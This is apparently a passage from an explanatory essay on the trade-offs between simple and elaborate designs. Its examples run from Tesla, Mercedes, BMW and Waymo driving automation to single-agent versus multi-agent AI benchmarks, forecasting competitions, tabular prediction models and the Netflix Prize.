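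The way Tesla sells the system also affects the figure. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Q3 2025* (2025) reports an announcement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company would stop selling FSD outright in February and offer only subscriptions. A buyer can now try it for $99 instead of several thousand dollars, which makes a high share easier to reach. But monthly payments are better evidence that people value what the system does today, because someone who only wants unsupervised driving can wait to subscribe until Tesla offers it.

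Tesla has its own reasons to promote subscriptions. Musk's 2025 pay award sets a target for active subscriptions, and Tesla uses the award's definition of the term. Tesla is therefore probably pushing subscriptions to some extent, but that alone can't explain why so many customers pay when they could refuse.

### Why Level 3 was hard to sell

When Mercedes-Benz introduced Level 3 automation, its chief executive, Ola Källenius, told Fortune (2021) that drivers would "win back time." A driver in a traffic jam could write emails or read the news while the car drove itself.

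In practice, Drive Pilot could free up little of a driver's time. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* explains that the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 miles per hour. It cost $2,500 a year, plus the cost of the necessary hardware. EVMagz adds that the system needed another vehicle to follow and that drivers had to resume control within ten seconds of a request. Drivers could watch a film, but they couldn't safely fall asleep.

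Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it introduced in January 2026. A spokesman said the company didn't want to offer a system without much benefit to customers, and expected to have a much more useful one within two or three years. Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* (McDee, 2026) gives the new system's price as $3,950 for three years, about half as much per year as Drive Pilot.

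BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the 7 Series two years after launching it. BMWBlog reports that the system worked at up to 60 kilometers per hour but not in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". BMWBlog lists the Level 3 system at €5,110 in Germany, while heise online's *Autonomous Driving* gives €6,000. BMW's hands-off Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3.

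Post's explanation is about cost as much as demand. More people might have bought Level 3 at €1,450, but BMW would probably have lost money on each sale. BMW Group described a car with lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), radar, ultrasonic sensors, a live high-definition map and a 5G connection. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would need to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to turn its newest Level 2 system into Level 3.

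Those extra parts show one way that autonomy can require complexity. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver is the backup if the brakes or software fail. A Level 3 car has to stay safe until the driver looks up and takes control, so it needs a second set of components as the backup.

The carmaker also takes on more legal risk at Level 3, because manufacturers are liable for driving at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2 (S&P Global, 2026). Under the United Nations rules that many countries follow, carmakers can introduce Level 2+ more widely once they have approval, but each country must adopt Level 3 into its own law. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 program in 2025 because of high costs, difficult validation and limited consumer interest.

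The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about whether people want to look away from the road. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) attributes BMW's withdrawal to the system's narrow range of uses and its price, and describes handing control back to the driver as an unsolved problem. S&P Global expects Level 2+ to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030, but thinks cheaper sensors and better software will improve the prospects for later Level 3 systems. Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system that would operate at up to 81 miles per hour.

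### Taxis without drivers

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. Alphabet's Waymo is the largest American operator of Level 4 taxis. In September 2026, it offered public service in 14 cities, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

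Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company, which then had about 4,000 cars, wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion to help pay for the expansion. Plans of this size show that investors expect demand, but fares may not yet cover the full cost of a ride.

State records provide better evidence of use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 51,000 a day. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, so each car in the state averaged at most about 24 rides a day. Waymo's cars drove nearly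 half of their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each paid ride, though human taxi drivers also spend much of their time driving to the next customer.

Passengers have been willing to pay extra. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected nearly 90,000 offers in San Francisco in March and April 2025. The average was $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. In another comparison around the end of 2025, Waymo's average was $19.69 and Uber's was $17.47, so Waymo's premium over Uber had fallen from 31% to about 13%.

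An Uber passenger can already read or sleep, so the premium for Waymo isn't a payment for being freed from driving. Some people may prefer to ride alone or think that the software drives more safely. Others may be trying something new, and a passenger who would have tipped an Uber driver $3 pays little or nothing extra for Waymo. With few cars on the road, Waymo could also fill them with only the people who liked it most, but it may need to lower prices to fill 20,000 cars.

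The company that runs the taxis gains more from autonomy than its passengers do because it doesn't have to pay drivers, but it still needs other workers. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. When a car sends a request for help, such as with getting around a blocked lane, an assistant gives it guidance but doesn't steer it. If each assistant costs $30 an hour and covers 43 cars, that comes to about 70 cents per car per hour, far less than a driver's wage. The company also has to pay for cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews.

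Waymo makes detailed maps before it starts service in an area and must update them when the roads change. The service can be highly autonomous for a passenger and still depend on a large organization. A private buyer couldn't maintain such an organization for one car, so taxis were a more practical first market for Level 4 autonomy.

### Many sensors or only cameras

Waymo and Tesla are taking opposite approaches to design complexity. Waymo's latest equipment has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Tesla removed radar from its main models several years ago, and its cars now drive with cameras alone, usually eight.

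More kinds of sensor help if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. But heavy rain or a software fault can affect both, so the improvement would be smaller. Musk argues that extra sensors can also make a car less safe, because their readings may conflict and the software then has to choose which to use. In the terms of McNerney and colleagues, a new sensor affects every part of the software that combines its data with data from the others.

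Using only cameras makes the car simpler but the software's task harder, because the software has to work out distances that lidar would measure directly. Tesla now relies on an end-to-end system, in which one trained model turns camera images into driving decisions. The company more than doubled the computing power at its Texas site in the first half of 2026, partly to develop that model. Much of the complexity has therefore moved from the car's hardware into the model and the computers that train it.

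| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for driving | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Areas with driverless public service, summer 2026 | 13 metropolitan areas | Six metropolitan areas, most of them newly opened |
| Driverless distance | 56.7 million miles by January 2025 | About 2 million miles by September 2026 |
| Cars sold to the public | None | 1.74 million with active FSD, all needing supervision |

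Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers at that time. The figure for Tesla's distance comes from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's third quarter. It also reports that Tesla started using the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi, in Austin on September 3. The American road safety regulator has sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

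Waymo is well ahead in driverless service. Its sensors may be one reason, but it also opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, years before Tesla, and chose to work on one area at a time. Tesla wanted a system cheap enough to put in every car it sold. If that system becomes safe without supervision, Tesla could expand much faster than a company that has to build and equip each taxi.

The safety evidence is also much stronger for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, though they published their methods and used data on crashes that companies must report to the government. The distance was too short to compare deaths, since American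 drivers cover about 80 million miles for each road death. Waymo's software has faults too, and InsideEVs reported a recall in November 2026 over how its cars handled instructions from people.

Tesla's 2 million driverless miles are too few to show whether cameras are enough. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as the average American driver, there would be only about a 1 in 40 chance of a death over that distance, so even a crash-free record would be weak evidence about the rate of fatal crashes. Results from supervised FSD don't resolve this, because the human supervisor prevents some accidents.

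The better design may also depend on who buys the car. Suppose the additional sensors cost $20,000 and last five years. They would cost about 46 cents per trip in a taxi that makes 24 trips a day, and about $3.65 per trip in a private car that makes three. A taxi company could sensibly choose the elaborate design while private drivers chose the simple one, even if both cared equally about safety.

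Waymo's elaborate design is also becoming simpler. Its previous cars had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the latest version has half as many of these sensors in total. Tesla's sensors are simpler, but its customers still need new hardware, because the company plans to offer unsupervised FSD only in cars with its latest equipment. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company passed over a popular question about upgrading older cars on its October call.

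### The value of an hour without driving

Sales figures show that people will pay for autonomy even when it doesn't free the driver. FSD requires the driver's full attention and sells well, while Level 3 systems partly freed the driver and sold badly.

A better comparison includes how often each system can be used. A buyer gains when

h × v > P

where *h* is the number of hours a year that the system can drive, *v* is what an hour of its help is worth to the driver, and *P* is the yearly price. Suppose someone drives 300 hours a year, of which 150 are on highways and 20 are in the slow highway traffic that suited early Level 3 systems.

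| System | Yearly price | Usable hours | Price per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's supervised FSD | $1,188 | 300 | $4 |
| Mercedes's Drive Pilot | $2,500 | 20 | $125 |
| A hypothetical Level 3 system for all highway driving at the same price | $2,500 | 150 | $17 |

A driver who valued relief from steering at $5 an hour and the freedom to read or work at $25 an hour would buy FSD and refuse Drive Pilot. The same driver would buy the hypothetical system, even though it has the same price and level of autonomy as Drive Pilot. Low sales of early Level 3 systems are therefore compatible with strong demand for freedom from watching the road. They don't prove that this demand exists, since nobody has yet sold a Level 3 system that works for most of an American driver's highway hours.

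Tesla says it will offer unsupervised FSD to private owners by the summer of 2027. If it sells supervised and unsupervised versions for the same car, the extra amount customers pay for the unsupervised one will directly measure how much they value not having to supervise the car. But the first unsupervised version will work only in approved areas, so drivers who seldom visit them might refuse it for the same reason they refused Drive Pilot.

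## Tests of simple designs against elaborate ones

Waymo and Tesla differ in too many ways, so their records can't be used to judge which kind of design is better. Researchers who study AI agents can run more controlled tests by giving the same model the same tasks and changing only the software around it. Most of these tests run without human involvement, so a single agent and a team of agents are equally autonomous. The results are therefore evidence about complexity, but rarely about autonomy.

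### What a fair comparison needs

An elaborate agent usually calls the model more often than a simple one, and extra calls can raise the score by themselves. Suppose a model solves a programming problem with probability *p*, and a test shows at once whether its program works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single agent succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time. A five-agent team that scored 95% would therefore do worse than five attempts by the single agent, even though it would score far higher than one attempt. A fair test gives both designs the same budget.

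It is less obvious which budget to equalize. A firm choosing a product cares about dollars, but prices change quickly, so researchers usually count tokens. In a pilot reported in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Equalizing total tokens would mostly penalize a team for having each agent read the same material again, but equalizing only written tokens leaves out that reading, which the customer still pays for.

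A fair comparison also requires the same tuning effort for both designs. Suppose two designs each solve half of all problems, and their developers try 50 versions of the elaborate one on the same 100 problems, but only one version of the simple one. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points. The best of 50 independent scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors too high, so the elaborate design will seem to lead by about 11 points. The false lead would be smaller if the versions resembled one another, and it would disappear if the developers tested the chosen version on problems they had not used in designing it.

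### Retrying, and a leaderboard that counts cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, applied this reasoning to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They re-ran three well-known agents. LDB debugs a program that fails the example tests, LATS explores alternative programs, and Reflexion writes down why the last attempt failed before trying again. The researchers compared them with three simple strategies:

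- "Retry" runs the model again, up to five times, if the program fails.
- "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random each time.
- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after failures.

The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced these agents did not test such baselines, so readers could easily attribute gains from extra attempts to planning or reflection.

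HumanEval is unusually well suited to retrying because its problems are short and come with example tests. A firm whose invoicing agent has no such tests can't tell when to stop retrying. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether debugging and reflection would help on harder programming tasks.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), much the same group, ran a larger comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. It comprised 21,730 agent runs, used nine models and nine benchmarks, and cost about $40,000. For each benchmark they plotted the accuracy-cost frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both measures. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. More reasoning by the same model did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

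On a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 to run and another cost $171, although their scores differed by only two percentage points. The agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffolds may explain only part of the difference in cost.

The leaderboard also contains evidence for more specialized designs. On two benchmarks, the researchers used the models of 2025 to compare a general scaffold with one specialized for that kind of task. The specialized scaffold was more accurate with 9 of 12 models or settings on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and with 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 cases.

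One specialized scaffold had an unfair advantage because its customer service instructions included examples taken from the test itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and then excluded the scaffold. Careful testing is expensive even without such mistakes. By the time of *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard held 242 completed evaluations that had cost about $46,000, or $190 each. A small firm may reasonably skip such tests and choose a design by reputation.

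### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of single agents with teams. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs, all with the same instructions and tools, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

| Design | How the agents work | Average turns per task | Average success |
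|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Centralized | A lead agent assigns the work and checks the results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they agree | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who also talk to one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

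On average, then, teams took more turns for almost no gain. But the averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
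| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. The centralized team scored 81% higher than the single agent.

In the Minecraft task, an agent has to make an object by finding a recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the result. A single agent did this in three turns. In a centralized team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

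Kim and colleagues also estimated when a task is already too easy for extra agents to help. In their statistical model, adding agents has a small positive effect of 0.040 and an interaction of −0.236 with the single agent's score. The two cancel out at

P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

standard deviations above the average score, or a success rate of about 45%. Below that rate, the rule favors a team, and above it a single agent.

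The estimate is rough because the 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tables also contain exceptions. A debating team did slightly better than the single agent on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, while a centralized team did worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Whether a team helps seems to depend more on how the work divides than on how hard it is.

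The budget was also small for working agents, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Four agents sharing it would have 1,200 each, which might not be enough both to reason and to coordinate, so a larger budget might have helped the teams. But centralized teams had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, so their customers would have paid more for each correct result.

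### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks, which failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They labeled over 1,600 records of agents at work using a list of 14 kinds of failure that six experts helped develop. The failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

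*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in an experiment with forecasting questions. In one, agents that criticized one another's estimates talked a minority out of a correct view. In the other, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

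A single agent can also misread its instructions or fail to check its work, so of these failures, only the disagreements and lost messages between agents are specific to teams. In Kim and colleagues' tests, such coordination failures appeared in 1.8% of cases for centralized teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones, which had the most connections. This fits McNerney and colleagues' argument that connections between parts cause more trouble than the number of parts.

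### Newer comparisons

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C*. Information theory then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. In plain terms, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes.

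One study compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same reasoning budget. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

The theory has two important limits. Models often overlook details in long texts, so a good summary may be more useful than the original, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The inequality also holds only if the single agent starts with all the material. If five agents search the web and together read more than one agent could, their messages contain information the single agent never saw.

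*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents designed automatically by software with a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote. The single model usually matched or beat the teams, which cost up to ten times as much. Many of the teams had themselves turned into something like a majority vote. In one system using GPT-5, the agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases.

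The researchers then wrote 588 problems that should suit a team, such as using long price tables to work out which of several investors first reached a profit target. Automatically designed teams still gained little. But a team the researchers designed themselves raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%, at about the same cost as the vote.

This result is striking evidence for elaborate design, but not purely for using teams of agents. Ordinary code directed the agents and compared the investors at the end, so much of the gain may have come from a good hand-written plan. The same people designed both the problems and the successful team, and they knew exactly how the work divided. A firm with a stable, well-understood process, such as Freeport-McMoRan's sales invoicing, might be in a similar position.

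Yang and Shi moved the comparison to customer service, where an agent has to follow company policy while a customer supplies information bit by bit. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. They tested a team of three agents, with one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on policy. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where Kim and colleagues' 45% rule clearly predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

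The team of agents had a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi disclosed. The agent that planned the work never saw the exact specifications of the tools, and when told to change records, the database agent followed its orders exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had built a repaired version but did not rerun the full test. The result is therefore strong evidence against that team and weaker evidence against agent teams in customer service generally. Results also depended on the simulated customer, since a different one turned a tie into a ten-point gain for the team.

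*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of the few comparisons that bear on autonomy, examined agents that write tests for other agents. A system with written guidance on how to evaluate produced an average of 289 lines of code. Alternatives without the guidance wrote 2.4 to 6.6 times as much, and much of the extra code never ran. The more autonomous alternatives wrote more code but not better tests, so the added complexity did not benefit a buyer.

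### What Anthropic's research system gains and costs

The best-known success for a team of agents is the system behind Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic described in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and sends other agents to search in parallel, and each returns a summary. Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its own research test. When asked to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that the account had persuaded him.

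The gain came with a large bill for tokens. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so the team used 3.75 times as many as the single agent. A team is worth using when

V > (C_team − C_single) / (P_team − P_single)

where *V* is the value of a completed task, *C* is the cost of a run and *P* is the chance of success. Suppose a single agent's run costs $1, a team's costs $3.75, and the 90.2% is an increase in the success rate.

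| Single agent's success rate | Team's success rate | Value at which the team breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | $30 |
| 25% | 48% | $12 |
| 50% | 95% | $6 |

These thresholds are low for professional research, since an analyst's hour costs far more than $30. They rise quickly as the gain shrinks. In Kim and colleagues' web research task, the best team gained only 2.9 percentage points, so at the same prices a task would have to be worth about $95 to justify using the team. Where a team does worse than one agent, as in the Minecraft task, no task value would justify it.

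Someone also has to build and maintain the team. If that costs $50,000 a year and each completed task is worth $100, the net gain in the middle row of the table is about $20 per task, so the firm needs about 2,500 tasks a year to break even.

The comparison did not give the two designs equal budgets. The buyer in the middle row could run the single agent three times for $3. If the runs were independent and the buyer could recognize a right answer, at least one run would succeed 58% of the time, compared with 48% for the team, which costs more. Anthropic attributes the team's advantage mainly to its ability to use enough tokens. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance.

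The team's searchers, however, used a cheaper model than its lead agent, so in dollars the team may have cost well below 3.75 times as much as the single agent. Retrying with a single agent is also useless if the job is so large that the agent fails every time. Anthropic recommends teams for valuable work with many parts that can be done in parallel, but considered them a poor fit for most programming, where the parts depend on one another.

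### Forecasting competitions

In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple forecasting methods were often as accurate as sophisticated ones. Some statisticians suspected that they had used the sophisticated methods badly, so Makridakis organized competitions in which experts could apply their own methods. This largely evened out the effort spent tuning each method, and entrants had to predict figures they had not seen.

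A typical simple method is exponential smoothing, which updates the last forecast by part of its error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual value − old forecast)

A high α makes the forecast respond quickly to recent changes, and a low one makes it steadier.

| Competition | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 series | Sophisticated methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones |
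| M3, 2000 | 3,003 series | The Theta method did best, and was later shown to be close to exponential smoothing with a trend |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 series | A mixture of exponential smoothing and a neural network won, about 9% more accurate than an average of three simple methods |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | Machine learning won, about 22% more accurate than the best simple benchmark |

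As late as M4, all six entries that relied purely on machine learning lost to the average of three simple methods. The main change in M5 was the data. Many series in M3 had fewer than 100 observations, which is very little data for learning a complicated pattern. For M5, Walmart provided more than five years of daily sales for thousands of related products, along with prices and special events, so a model could learn from one product how another was likely to sell.

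Even in M5, only about 7.5% of the teams beat the best simple benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. An elaborate method was the best choice for an expert who could tune it, but most people who tried one would have done better with the benchmark. The winners' advantage was also much smaller for single products in single stores than for totals across many products and stores, so a manager restocking one shelf would have gained less than the overall figure suggests.

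Forecasters had less to learn from in financial markets. In the 2022–2023 M6 competition, entrants predicted how 100 stocks and funds would rank by return. Only about a quarter of the teams beat a forecast that treated every rank as equally likely. Traders tend to remove any pattern they find by acting on it, so a method that closely fits past data may fail the next month.

### Tables of data

Many business predictions start from a table, such as a list of customers with their location, past purchases and payment record. For years, the usual choice was gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short sequence of questions, such as whether a customer has paid late before, and each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier ones left:

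F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η × h_m(x)

Here *F* is the prediction after *m* trees, *h* is the new tree and η limits the size of each correction. Hundreds of trees are hard to read, but they train quickly and need little adjustment.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, most with about 10,000 rows, and tuned each method a similar amount. The trees performed better, partly because useless columns hurt their performance less. McElfresh and colleagues (2023) used 176 datasets and found that the difference between the two methods was often either negligible or smaller than the gain from lightly tuning the trees.

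The results have since shifted. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets, found that neural networks had caught up when researchers gave them enough computing time and averaged several versions. On smaller datasets, models already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables did best. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that one of these models, TabPFN, took 2.8 seconds to beat a group of other methods tuned for four hours. In 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that their model TabICLv2, without tuning, had overtaken a tuned version of TabPFN's successor on TabArena.

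A firm with 2,000 customers can therefore get better predictions from a far more complex model while doing less work itself. This is perhaps the clearest case of complexity moving from the firm's work into the model, because tuning and combining methods was the complicated part of the older approach. Trees still have advantages for very large tables and for firms that need thousands of predictions a second on ordinary computers.

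### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The next year, the leading team achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms. Netflix's engineers found that combining two of them would improve accuracy by roughly 7.5%, so the other 105 added only about one percentage point. The company adapted those two to its much larger collection of ratings and began using them.

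A merged team won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with an even larger combination of models, which achieved an improvement of 10.06%. Netflix never used it. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked there, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming, and what people watched had become more informative than their star ratings.

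The Netflix Prize rewarded only accuracy, so the winning design was elaborate. Netflix chose a much simpler one for everyday use. Benchmarks that rank AI agents only by score create the same incentive, so the top-ranked agents may be an equally poor guide to what firms will pay to use.

### When each kind of design wins

Simple designs have tended to do better when there was little data to learn from, when each step depended on the one before, when the budget was tight, or when conditions changed after the designers had finished. Elaborate designs have done better when the work divided into parts that different agents or methods could do separately and the gain outweighed the extra cost.

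Several of the strongest simple designs have many parts. A five-answer vote calls the model five times, and the benchmark in M4 averaged three forecasting methods. But the parts don't depend on one another, so one can fail without causing errors in the rest, and a programmer can replace one without changing the others. These designs have little complexity by McNerney and colleagues' measure. A buyer should be reluctant to pay for connections between parts.

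The rule about scarce data fails when a model has already been trained on other data, as TabPFN has. Dividing work among agents also doesn't help if the work is divided badly. Jwalapuram and colleagues' investor problems were ideal for a team, but only the hand-designed team took much advantage of that. Difficulty is also an unreliable guide. Kim and colleagues found that teams help most when a single agent is weak, but the automatically designed teams brought a large gain only on very hard mathematics with the strongest models. Teams may help only when agents are good enough to coordinate but not so good that they need no help, and that range will probably change with each new model.

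A firm may not have to choose one design for all its work. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) tested an agent that started with a small effort and expanded it when necessary. It completed every task and used 90.9% fewer tokens than an agent that read widely from the start, which also completed every task. But its overall cost was only 16% lower than that of a more careful agent, and the researchers had constructed the tasks. The approach also depends on noticing when a small effort has failed, which is easier when a program fails its tests than when a plausible invoice has the wrong total.
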